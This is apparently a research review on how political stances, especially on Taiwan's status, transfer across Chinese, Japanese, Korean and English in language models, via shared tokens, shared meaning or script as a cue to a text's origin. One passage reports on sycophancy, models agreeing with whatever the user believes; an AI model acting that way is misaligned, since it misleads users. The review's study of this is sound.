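The results for the two copies of English are a poor guide to real languages. Gaber and colleagues tested this with "anchored Arabic". They replaced an Arabic token with an English one only where their dictionary matched it directly to a single English token, and left everything else in Arabic script. For example, a sentence about a small boy using a dictionary had English tokens for "used" and "dictionary" but kept the Arabic words for "small" and "boy". The shared tokens made up 8% of the vocabulary and covered 47% of the English text and 34.6% of the Arabic text.

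The score was 51.7% when the two copies of English shared the same set of tokens. It was 1.6% for English and anchored Arabic, indistinguishable from the 0.9% for ordinary Arabic. Replacing every word had given 12.6%. Gaber and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to low coverage and say linguistic differences may also play a role.

This is a serious problem for the shared-token view because Japanese looks more like anchored Arabic than like a copy of Chinese. If half the tokens in a Japanese text are kana, shared Han tokens can cover at most about half of the text, and less if forms such as 経済 are excluded. The most frequent tokens, which had a large effect in the copies of English, are also mostly different. Apart from punctuation and digits, the most common tokens in Chinese include function words such as 的 and 是, where Japanese uses の and です.

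The comparison has a weakness, though. The invented names in Gaber and colleagues' Arabic documents were in Arabic script, so English and anchored Arabic probably shared no token for the fact's subject. A statement about Taiwan is different because Chinese and Japanese share the token for Taiwan.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a case more like this one in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025). They trained very small models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on facts about where and when people were born and died. They used two artificial languages with different words for everything except names, cities and years. The models were almost always right when asked in the language in which they had learned a fact, and right between 40% and 100% of the time when asked in the other language, depending on the training data. These percentages are not comparable with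 equivalence scores, but they suggest that sharing the names and the answers can help a lot in carrying facts from one language to the other.

Blum and colleagues found that facts transferred between languages more easily when the model had difficulty telling which language it was reading. They showed this with a model that read one letter at a time. Facts transferred well when both languages were in lower case, but fewer did when one language was in capitals, although the words were the same. Kana probably have a similar effect, because they identify a text as Japanese even if it shares all its kanji with Chinese.

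Blum and colleagues also found that four recent full-sized models gave more consistent factual answers between English and another language when the two shared more tokens, with an average correlation of 0.69. Languages that share many tokens with English tend to resemble it in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that shared tokens cause the consistency.

### Evidence from Han characters

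Few experiments have directly varied the overlap between Chinese and Japanese. *Chinese-Japanese Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Using Sub-character Level Information* did so in 2019, before the current generation of models. It trained translation systems on Chinese and Japanese sentences without marking which were translations of each other. The systems had to learn how the languages correspond without those pairings, so shared tokens should have been especially useful.

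Zhang and Komachi, who ran the experiment, selected 300,000 sentences for each of three target rates of shared tokens. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Share of tokens in common | Japanese to Chinese | Chinese to Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7 | 25.2 |
| 70% | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 28.8 |

Increasing token overlap from 50% to 70% helped by three or four points, but increasing it from 70% to 90% made almost no difference. However, the sentences with more shared tokens may have been easier to translate. The tokens were also built from strokes, not whole characters. Current models don't split characters this way, so the 70% threshold may not apply to them.

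Historical texts are a harsher test. For centuries, educated people in Korea and Japan wrote in forms of Classical Chinese, the literary language of premodern China. Researchers working on these documents often add Classical Chinese texts to their training data, assuming the shared script will help. In *When Does Classical Chinese Help?*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on translation, finding names and restoring punctuation.

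Classical Chinese barely helped with Korean documents. Adding it to the full set of Korean documents lowered translation scores for royal records by about 1.5 BLEU points and raised them for literary works by 0.84. Changes in the other two tasks were not statistically significant. Differences in characters were not the obstacle, because although about a third of the distinct characters in the Korean texts were missing from the Classical Chinese ones, they made up less than 2% of the text.

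The result was different for Japanese documents, for which Song and colleagues had only 1,371 translated paragraphs from Japan's early court histories. Adding Classical Chinese raised the translation score from 26.0 to 37.1, while adding the Korean documents instead raised it to 45.1. The Korean texts may have helped more because the Japanese paragraphs were about Korea and a Korean institution had translated them. Classical Chinese also helped with Korean documents when the researchers held back nearly all the Korean data, but the benefit fell below 5.5% once the Korean data exceeded an eighth of the Classical Chinese data.

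These results probably understate how much the script helps, because both models had already been trained on a lot of Chinese before the experiments added more. The model for finding names and punctuation had learned from a large collection of Classical Chinese, and the translation model came from Alibaba, whose models are trained on a great deal of Chinese. A model trained to find names only in Classical Chinese did slightly better on Korean literary works than one trained on Korean royal records (72.6 against 70.8 out of 100). Knowledge of Classical Chinese clearly carried over to the Korean texts, even though adding more of it did little.

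*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also provides some evidence from inside a modern model. One table compares 15 languages by how far they involve the same neurons, the individual units of the network. Chinese and Japanese score 0.644, the highest value for either language. Chinese and English score 0.505, and Japanese and English 0.446. The shared-token view predicts this pattern, but shared vocabulary could also explain it. The table omits Korean, which would help separate the two explanations.

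### False friends

Words that are written the same but have different meanings show the effect of a shared token more clearly, because the wrong meaning is easy to recognise. 勉強 means "to study" in Japanese and "reluctant" or "to force" in Chinese. 主人 can mean "host" in both languages, but it is also a common word for "husband" in Japanese and can mean "owner" in Chinese.

*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya et al.) includes Chinese–Japanese false friends in a test covering four language pairs. *Doppelganger-JC* (Kitamura, Huang and Aizawa, 2025) presents a larger test of 1,290 words for Chinese and Japanese alone. Models must choose a word's meaning in one of the languages, choose its meaning in a sentence, and translate sentences that contain it.

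The table shows the percentage of correct answers for words whose meanings differ completely, with four choices and no sentence for context:

| | Meaning in Japanese | Meaning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese students in Japan | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| llm-jp (Japan) | 64.9 | 28.5 |
| ELYZA (Japan, based on Llama 3) | 53.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (China) | 30.6 | 62.9 |
| Baichuan2 (China) | 20.9 | 60.3 |
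| Llama 3.1 (United States) | 41.2 | 49.6 |

The Japanese models scored near chance on Chinese, as did the Chinese models on Japanese. Llama 3.1 scored between the two groups in both languages. Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the Japanese and Chinese models are biased towards the meaning in their main language.

A lack of knowledge could explain some of these errors. The developers of llm-jp trained it on 592 billion tokens of Japanese and only 0.8 billion of Chinese, so it may never have learned many of the Chinese meanings. But that doesn't explain the type of error. When the models chose a wrong translation, they chose one that kept the original word 66–86% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would give about a third, although that option was also more like the correct answer than the others were. When five of the models wrote their own translations, they wrongly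 kept the word in 23–54% of sentences translated from Japanese to Chinese and 22–33% of those from Chinese to Japanese.

Putting the word in a Japanese sentence often corrected the error, raising Qwen2.5's accuracy from 30.6% to 59.1% and Baichuan2's from 20.9% to 57.1%. Models also made fewer errors with words that are different parts of speech in the two languages. These were all fairly small models from 2023 to 2025, and the best current ones probably do much better.

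The false friends could test the role of tokens more precisely. 主人 has the same code points in Simplified Chinese and Japanese, but the second character of 勉強 has a different code point in Simplified Chinese (勉强). If shared tokens cause the errors, models should make more of them with words like 主人 than with ones like 勉強. Kitamura and colleagues count an error in either spelling, so their totals do not separate the two kinds.

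### From facts to stances

These experiments concern facts, translation, language skills and the meanings of words, and none measured a political stance. Unlike the invented facts, a stance may differ between the two languages. The English and Arabic documents described the same company selling the same bicycles, but Chinese and Japanese newspapers often describe Taiwan's status differently.

As a rough calculation, suppose that stances behaved like the invented facts and that all documents in the same language had equal weight. If a Chinese document had 10% of the effect of a Japanese one on Japanese answers, Chinese text would have to outnumber opposing Japanese text by ten to one to cancel it. At 60%, about 1.7 to one would be enough. Nobody has measured the figure for Chinese and Japanese. The results for anchored Arabic suggest that it is very low, while the argument about shared names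 suggests that it is higher.

Blum and colleagues give another reason to expect less transfer for stances. In their artificial languages, some birth years were more common in one language than in the other. More facts transferred between the languages when they added facts that evened out these differences, and fewer when they added facts that widened them. A model is more likely to keep two languages apart if knowing the language helps it predict what comes next. Knowing the language certainly helps with text about Taiwan's status, so models may be most likely to separate Chinese from Japanese on the most disputed subjects.

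Nearly identical representations of 台湾 in Chinese and Japanese would also be weak evidence that a stance transfers between the languages. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each and varied how much of the vocabulary each language received. A fairer division made the models represent translated sentences much more similarly in their early and middle layers, but it hardly changed how much training on one language improved prediction of the other. Adding English text made the models slightly worse at predicting Chinese under every tokenizer. The researchers did not vary the vocabulary overlap itself, so their result does not count directly against the view that shared tokens carry stances.

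If shared tokens do carry stances, the effect should be easiest to find on subjects that Japanese writers rarely discuss, such as a dispute within a mainland province or the reputation of a minor Party official. Classical Chinese helped with the Japanese court histories because there was little else to learn from, and a model may similarly have learned about the names involved in these subjects mostly from Chinese text. The effect should be harder to find on Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu Islands, because Japanese newspapers have written about them for decades.

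## The view that stances travel through meaning, whatever the script

"Taiwan is part of China" means the same thing in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. If a model represents all four versions alike and bases its answer on that representation, training it on the Chinese version will change its answer in every language.

As a rough model, the stance s on a statement q in language ℓ has one part that all languages share and one part specific to ℓ:

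s_ℓ(q) = m(q) + d_ℓ(q)

Training in Chinese can change both m and the Chinese part, d_zh. The Chinese score then changes by Δm + Δd_zh, and the score in every other language changes by Δm. In the strongest version of this view, d is always zero and a model answers the same way in every language. In a weaker version, answers can differ between languages, but training mostly changes m, so the scores in all languages change by similar amounts and the gaps between them stay about the same size.

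### Similar representations in different languages

Models can develop similar representations even when they are trained on different languages. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared models trained on English, Chinese or French and found similar representations, especially in the middle layers. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), Zhou, Salhan and colleagues tested whether such similarity affects a model's answers. They took the internal state of an English-only model, rotated it to fit the coordinates of a German-only model, and inserted it into the German-only model while that model was completing a factual sentence. In most cases, the German model then gave the English model's answer.

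This is impressive, but it doesn't show that training transfers. The two models shared no parameters, so further training of the English one would not have changed the German one. When Gaber and colleagues trained a single model on two copies of English, matching structure was not enough for transfer there either. Transfer requires a model to use the same vectors for both languages, not just vectors that would match after a rotation.

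There is good evidence that multilingual models do this for grammar. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's internal state that determines, for example, whether "he" or "she" follows "Mary lied because". They found the direction using sentences in one language, then changed the model's state along it on sentences in another. They studied four small models and 15 languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean, although not every language has every construction. The directions worked across languages much better than in control tests, even between languages that share no script. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) similarly reports that one internal feature was among the most influential for grammatical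 gender in all 15 tested languages that mark it.

However, Boguraev and colleagues found more sharing between languages with similar grammar. Those languages also tend to have more tokens in common, and the researchers could not separate the two influences in their data.

The common representation may also be closer to some languages than to others. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that changes to a model's internal state worked better when the researchers derived them from English text, even if the output was in another language. The models had learned mostly from English. If they process other languages through a representation close to English, training in English could affect every language, and more strongly than training in Chinese would. A model trained on a lot of Chinese might behave differently, but these results don't show whether it would.

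### English manifestos and five languages

The best evidence about political opinions is the study by Weeber and colleagues, published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They took 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties, and sorted them into eight issues, such as environmental protection, migration, and law and order. Of the 15 models they screened, the six with robust opinions were Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

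Before any political training, these models gave much the same opinions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Language had no significant effect on the overall left–right position, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English. Opinions differed much more between models than between languages. The models did not reproduce the considerable variation in political views that surveys find between European countries.

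Weeber and colleagues then trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 to move left or right. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from manifestos originally written in English, and put each into a question asking whether the model agreed. They used each question twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, which made 20,000 examples. To move a model to the left, they rewarded it for agreeing with the left-wing statements and disagreeing with the right-wing ones, so it could not do well by simply agreeing more often.

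The opinions moved in all five languages. The shifts to the right were larger, probably because the models had started out on the left. In Phi-3.5, no difference between languages after training was statistically significant. In Llama 3.1, the only significant difference was on the welfare state after training to the right. The models' free-form summaries of political topics also changed in the expected direction, so the training had affected more than their choice between "agree" and "disagree".

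"Near-uniform" is a fair description, but these tests could easily have missed modest differences because they included few statements on some topics, such as 16 on migration and 19 on law and order.

A bigger problem with applying the result to Chinese and Japanese is that all five languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. "Immigration", "police" and "justice" are spelled the same in English and French. European political vocabulary draws heavily on Latin, as East Asian political vocabulary does on Chinese, so the five languages probably share many tokens in the kind of text that Weeber and colleagues used. The result therefore also fits the view that tokens carry stances. The near-zero transfer of facts between English and partly anglicised Arabic makes that explanation less likely, but the study's results don't rule it out.

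Weeber and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms: English may dominate the models' other languages, or training in any language might affect all the others. They trained only in English, so they could not tell which is right. The answer matters a great deal for whether a stance learned in Chinese would spread to other languages.

### Effects that cross scripts

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to the Chinese case. It presents a set of moral dilemmas built around 12 "Chinese Social Values", including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The Communist Party promotes the same 12 as "core socialist values". The researchers took topics from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and had a Chinese model write dilemmas in which one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it. People then checked the 14,400 dilemmas that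 were kept and their translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

Xu and colleagues did not train the models any further. For each value, they averaged the model's internal state over the options that upheld it (μ⁺) and over those that did not (μ⁻), and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|

While the model was answering, they added v to its internal state h, so that h became h + αv, with α set to 1. They did this only in the half of its layers where the two averages were furthest apart, and only where h already pointed slightly in the direction of v.

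Vectors learned from Chinese dilemmas increased support for the values in five other languages. It is unclear whether Japanese was one of them, because Xu and colleagues do not list the languages in their discussion of this test. They translated the test questions into French and Vietnamese specially for it, so at most three of the dataset's other five languages could have been included.

Japanese does appear in their main experiment, where the vectors may have come from each language's own data. Steering made Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, choose the option that upheld the value more often, by 5.6 percentage points in Chinese, 7.3 in English, 7.9 in Russian and 9.3 in Japanese. Much of the Japanese increase came from the rule of law, where the gain was 29 points.

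These results suggest that some value-related directions are common to several languages and scripts. They are weaker evidence about political stances, because the rejected options involve things like nepotism, laziness and revenge, so the vectors may represent ordinary good behaviour more than anything distinctively Chinese. Xu and colleagues also changed the model's state while it was answering, so the experiment shows what a common direction can do once it exists, but not whether reading Chinese text would strengthen it.

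Two other studies did train models. In June 2026, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a version of Llama 3.1 that had already learned from 3,000 texts encouraging compassion for animals. They gave one copy 5,000 English examples of helpful answers and another copy 5,000 English examples of programming. They then tested both on 30 questions in English about the treatment of animals and 84 in other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese:

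| | English questions | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the English training | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| After training on helpful answers | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| After training on programming | 65.2% | 48.6% |

The two trained copies differed by 32 points in English and 26 in the other languages. The English column comes from a separate run, so its gap differs slightly. Training on helpful answers lowered the score by 24 points in English and 16 in the other languages. About two thirds of the change was in the formula's common part.

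This evidence is tentative because each language other than English had at most about ten questions. The copy trained on helpful answers also did badly on control questions, so the training may have damaged the model generally instead of changing its values.

The language a model replies in is another complication. In a second test, on moral reasoning, this copy replied in Hindi to only 23% of the Hindi questions, compared with 60% for the programming copy. When a model replies in English to a Hindi question, its answer may reflect the values it expresses in English. Anyone measuring transfer into Japanese should therefore check that the model answers in Japanese.

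Seawell and colleagues conclude from a contrast between the two tests that compassion for animals crosses languages and general moral reasoning doesn't. On moral reasoning, the programming copy led by 25.5 points in English, but the two copies were level once the researchers added Malay and Hindi. Language cannot be the main reason the lead disappeared, because in the multilingual run the gap on the same 67 English questions was only 2.8 points.

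The other study concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to be less sycophantic using only English examples. On Chinese translations of the test questions, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 97.5% to 75.2% overall and from 98.4% to 62.3% on political questions, the largest drop. English and Chinese have few tokens in common, so shared characters are a poor explanation for this transfer. However, sycophancy is a general behavior, and a model could lose it without changing its position on any issue.

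Abilities can also transfer between scripts. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that after fine-tuning only in English, changes in general-knowledge scores were strongly correlated across English, Chinese and Japanese.

### Values that did not move together

An earlier study seems to contradict all this. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned small versions of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian text. The texts were Wikipedia articles, the Bible and the Quran, plus a set of news articles in English. They then tested the models in 13 languages, including Korean but not Chinese or Japanese, with 237 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Each question was a sentence with a gap, such as "It is ___ to do interesting work", and the model's answer was whichever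 of two words it gave the higher probability.

The religious texts changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, and the other texts between 7% and 35%. The language of the test mainly determined how many answers changed and which ones. After fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences in one language, an average of 82% of the Romanian answers stayed the same, but only 48% of the Urdu ones. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the model stores cultural values separately for each language, since shared values should have changed more uniformly.

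That inference is reasonable, but the uneven changes may have a simpler explanation. If two words are almost equally probable, any further training may reverse their order, and these near-ties will occur on different questions in different languages. Uneven changes would then be weak evidence about where values are stored.

The training was also very different. Weeber and colleagues rewarded their models for specific opinions, while Choenni and colleagues trained theirs to fill gaps in texts that mostly had nothing to do with the survey. Their main model had only 300 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Phi-3.5. One of their results even fits the idea of common representations, because the values the model expressed in different languages became more alike after training in a single language. Training on four languages together preserved more of the differences.

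Models often answer differently in different languages, so the strongest version of the meaning view is still wrong. Xu and colleagues asked a Mistral model whether it would build resorts in a mountainous county despite the damage to wildlife. On a scale from 0 to 4, its support was 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

Larger studies also find gaps between languages on political questions. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers about the war in Ukraine varied with the language of the question, in a pattern resembling public opinion and votes at the United Nations. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), every model was more favourable to China when the questions were in Mandarin instead of English. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports average political scores from −2.5 in Portuguese to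 1.2 in Northern Sotho. Japanese scored −0.9 and Korean −0.1, but both scores are uncertain enough that the difference may not be real.

Gaps like these don't refute the weaker version, in which d can be large as long as training acts mainly on m. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' political positions varied across 14 languages, yet a simple change to the same models' internal states moved their answers in several of those languages.

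### Arabic, Hebrew and the meaning of "script overlap"

Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) appear to dismiss the role of script altogether in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, where a heading states their conclusion: "Script overlap is not a transfer mechanism." They fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects, then tested the models in Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are Semitic languages like Arabic, and in Japanese, Korean and French for comparison.

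Two OpenAI models improved greatly, and in every language. The larger one gained 44 points in Hebrew, 41 in Maltese, 33 in French, 32 in Korean, 29 in Japanese and 22 in Amharic. Most of the other models did well from the start and hardly changed. Letting the two OpenAI models reason before answering, with no extra training, helped them about as much as the Arabic training did. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught these models how to handle the question format.

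To test the role of script, they asked whether Hebrew gained more than its starting score would predict. Hebrew and Arabic are both written from right to left in abjads, scripts that mainly write consonants. The estimated advantage for Hebrew was 4.9 points with a standard error of 4.2, which is not convincingly different from zero but is too imprecise to exclude an advantage of ten points.

But Arabic and Hebrew have no letters in common. ש and ش both stand for the sound "sh" and have a common ancestor, but they look different and have different Unicode code points. Apart from digits, punctuation and the occasional foreign word, the Hebrew text a model receives shares no characters with the Arabic text. The researchers tested whether it helps for two scripts to be of the same *type*. Chinese and Japanese share the actual characters, so this test has no bearing on them.

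Persian would have been a better choice. It is unrelated to Arabic but uses the Arabic alphabet with a few extra letters, and it has borrowed many Arabic words. Japanese has a similar relationship to Chinese. If training in Arabic helped Persian more than it helped comparable languages in other scripts, shared letters or shared vocabulary would be the likely reason.

### Broad attitudes and particular facts

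Script seems to matter more for facts than for attitudes. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that accuracy was 13% lower when a question was in a different script from the language the knowledge came from. When the two languages shared a script, the gap was not significant. Part of the problem was recognising names, and supplying the name in its original language helped most when the scripts differed. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed particular facts from a model's Persian training data to see whether it could still learn them from English. The model learned only a small fraction of them, mostly general facts about subjects common in the English text.

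The studies of values all concern broad dispositions: a left–right leaning, compassion for animals, a willingness to contradict the user. A model can apply these to any statement it understands, in any language. A position on Taiwan's status is more like a fact, because it is attached to a name. If a model stores "Taiwan is a province" the way it stores a company's products, the results for facts suggest that script will matter. But if it has learned something more general, such as siding with Beijing on territorial questions, the position could appear even in languages with no Chinese characters.

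The manifesto study doesn't show which of these is more likely. Its 10,000 statements covered politics in general rather than one disputed territory, and an opinion on a single issue might spread less evenly.

### What should happen in Korean and English

Suppose that training on Chinese text raises a model's agreement score for a statement by 0.3 in Chinese. If stances transfer through meaning, the scores in Japanese, Korean and English should all rise by similar amounts. The strongest version of this view predicts a rise of about 0.3 in each language, while the weaker version allows a smaller but equal rise in all three. The shared-token view predicts a larger rise in Japanese than in Korean or English.

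English could depart from this pattern for reasons unrelated to characters. Models are usually trained on far more English than Korean or Japanese, which may make their opinions in English harder to change. But if English is the hub, those opinions might change more than the ones in Korean or Japanese. Grammar could also matter, if opinions follow the pattern that Boguraev and colleagues found for syntax. Chinese word order is closer to English than to Japanese or Korean, so opinions in English might change the most, with Japanese and Korean about equal. Korean is therefore the more useful comparison for Japanese.

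None of these studies trained a model on a political position in Chinese and then measured it in Japanese, Korean and English, so the prediction remains untested. The meaning view also predicts, within Chinese alone, that the same sentences will have the same effect in training, and get the same answers in testing, whether they are in Simplified or Traditional characters.

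## The view that script tells a model where a text comes from

A change of script alone can change a model's answer about Taiwan, so meaning cannot fully explain the answer. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the US chipmaker Nvidia, whether the sentence "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" is true. The probability of a yes was 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 for the same words in Traditional characters, and 0.03 in English.

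A plausible reason is that script is a good guide to who wrote a text. Most people who write about Taiwan in Simplified characters live in mainland China, where it is official policy that Taiwan is part of China, while most who write about it in Traditional characters live in Taiwan or Hong Kong. A model predicts the next word better if it learns this difference, and one or two characters are often enough to tell the scripts apart. On this view, script is a cue to a text's origin, and it keeps political stances separate instead of carrying them between languages. Capital letters had a similar effect in Blum and colleagues' experiment with artificial languages.

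### The same sentences in two scripts

Ko used 22 pairs of opposing statements. Sixteen are about Taiwan's status. In each, one statement fits the constitution and actual government of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name), and the other gives Beijing's position. For example, one pair is "Taiwan has a president directly elected by its people" and "Taiwan has no president, only a regional leader". Three pairs are about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the last three are controls about other countries, such as whether Japan is a country or a province of another one.

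To make the Simplified version, a program replaced each Traditional character with its Simplified counterpart and left the wording alone. It converted the whole prompt, including the instructions. The models then had to answer yes or no to every statement, under three wordings of the question. The score for pair i in script s is

dᵢₛ = P̄(yes | Taiwanese statement) − P̄(yes | Beijing's statement)

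where P̄ is the average probability over the three wordings. Index S is the mean score over all n pairs:

Sₛ = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢₛ

The score is +1 if the model always accepts the Taiwanese statement and rejects Beijing's, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it favours neither. The subtraction matters because models can tend to say yes or no whatever the statement. In Traditional characters, Bolt rejected "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", but it also rejected "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China", with a yes probability of 0.12.

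The other model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives Index S and the script gap (Traditional minus Simplified, before rounding) for both:

| | Traditional | Simplified | English | Script gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Bolt: Taiwan's status | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 | 0.53 |
| Nvidia's Bolt: 1989 | +0.34 | +0.20 | +0.43 | 0.13 |
| Nvidia's Bolt: other countries | +0.96 | +0.94 | +0.99 | 0.02 |
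| Qwen: Taiwan's status | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Qwen: 1989 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.06 | 0.10 |
| Qwen: other countries | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.94 | 0.02 |

Bolt's average answers about Taiwan were almost the same in Traditional Chinese as in English, but very different in Simplified Chinese. On one pair of opposing statements, "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic of China" and "Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China", Bolt's score was −0.84 in Simplified characters, but +0.81 in English and +0.75 in Traditional characters.

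Qwen leaned towards Beijing in every version, but most strongly in Simplified characters. Its smaller gap may partly reflect a weaker response to Traditional script. It answered 42 of the 81 open questions written in Traditional characters in Simplified ones, while Bolt did so only 11 times.

The controls show that neither model is simply worse at reading Simplified Chinese. But the control questions are very easy, and the scores are so close to the maximum that there was little room for a gap to appear. A harder control would use a subject that people dispute elsewhere but on which mainland and Taiwanese writers agree. The provenance view predicts no script gap there either.

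The gap on the 1989 questions is small, possibly because mainland censors mostly remove discussion of the crackdown instead of arguing about it. A larger share of the Simplified text on the subject may therefore come from writers abroad. This is little more than a guess, since there are only three pairs.

Sixteen pairs is also a small sample, and Bolt's Simplified score could plausibly lie between −0.22 and +0.31. The gap is clearer, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.73 for Bolt and 0.21 to 0.37 for Qwen. Ko ran heavily compressed versions of both models, which store most parameters in about two bits each, and notes that compression may affect a model's stance. Ko also switched off step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

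Ko is also a member of Taiwan's parliament and acknowledges that the positive end of the scale is the author's own position, which is a good reason not to read +1 as "unbiased". This matters less for the script gap, because both sides of the comparison use the same statements and reversing the scale would not change the size of the gap.

The gap also appeared in modified versions of the two models released by other people. In the modified Qwen, a four-sentence system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) stating that Taiwan is a sovereign state reduced the gap from 0.35 to 0.02. In the modified Bolt, adding the average difference between Traditional and Simplified prompts to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) did not noticeably reduce the gap.

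### How next-word prediction could produce the gap

Ko checked whether script predicts politics in a random sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents from FineWeb-2, a public pretraining dataset. A program searched every document that mentioned Taiwan for two lists of terms. One list contained terms typical of Beijing's framing, such as 台湾当局 ("the Taiwan authorities") and 祖国统一 ("reunification of the motherland"). The other contained terms that treat Taiwan as a state, such as 台湾总统 ("president of Taiwan") and the names of its parliament and cabinet.

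| | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the sample | 626,143 | 113,857 |
| Documents that mention Taiwan | 35,050 | 17,781 |
| Of these, with a term from Beijing's framing | 14.5% | 3.9% |
| Of these, with a term that treats Taiwan as a state | 4.5% | 11.4% |

These percentages imply that about 5,080 Simplified documents (14.5% of 35,050) and 690 Traditional ones (3.9% of 17,781) have Beijing's framing. Simplified documents therefore make up about 88% of all the documents with that framing. This is partly because two thirds of the documents that mention Taiwan are in Simplified characters, but a Simplified document is also 3.7 times as likely as a Traditional one to have that framing.

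To see what a model would learn from this, suppose that each document with a listed term counts as one choice between the two kinds of term. This is a simplification, since some documents probably contain both. Simplified text then has about 5,080 choices of Beijing's framing and 1,580 of the other kind, while Traditional text has about 690 and 2,030. A model that ignored script would have to predict Beijing's framing at the overall rate of 62% in both, whereas one that used script could predict it 76% of the time in Simplified text and 25% of the time in Traditional text.

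The second model predicts this choice better, with an average loss (−log p) of about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for the model that ignores script. Pretraining will therefore tend to make a model sensitive to script, even if nobody intends it and there is no rule about politics.

The same idea can be written as a mixture of sources:

p(x | c) = Σₖ p(k | c) · p(x | c, k)

Here c is the text so far, x is a possible next token and k is a kind of source, such as mainland newspapers or Taiwanese blogs. The first factor is how likely the source is, given the text so far, and the second is how likely that source is to continue the text with x. Simplified characters raise the first factor for mainland sources. After a question about Taiwan's status, this also raises the probability that the next token is "yes". The model doesn't need an explicit list of sources, as long as it predicts roughly as if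 it had one.

A web address could give a model similar information, but script seems to add more. On domains not tied to a country, such as .com, 13.9% of the Simplified documents about Taiwan contained Beijing's framing, compared with 3.8% of the Traditional ones.

The audit has two weaknesses. More than 80% of the documents about Taiwan contained no term from either list, so the audit measures political vocabulary, not the stance of a typical document. FineWeb-2 is also not the training data of either model. Nvidia's documentation lists some later training data that Chinese models generated, which could also have contributed to Bolt's gap. The audit shows that a model could learn the pattern from such text, but not that Bolt learned it this way.

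### Other comparisons of the two scripts

Ko's earlier paper, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), used only Traditional characters and English. It suggested in February that Simplified questions might draw more answers in line with Beijing's position, even from Western models. Because Ko made this prediction before testing it, the October result is more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards.

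Ko took the method of converting the characters, and 14 of the 22 pairs, from Hsiao's *Same Statement, Different Script* (2026). According to Ko, Hsiao found that the conversion moved commercial models towards Beijing's position too. The two studies share many statements, so they are not fully independent.

Ko also mentions a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty whose maintainers report a much larger effect in Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3 passed all ten of the benchmark's basic questions in Traditional characters and only one in Simplified characters. This result calls for some caution because the benchmark scores answers by searching for forbidden phrases. When Ko applied its rules to Bolt's open answers, 64 of the 89 that failed did not assert Beijing's position, and many of those 64 only reported it as Beijing's view or denied it.

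Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) found more mixed results in a larger study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They tested seven Western models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini, Llama and Claude, in late 2024 and early 2025. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by one of 1,147 subjects sensitive in China, such as censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, or one of 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each script.

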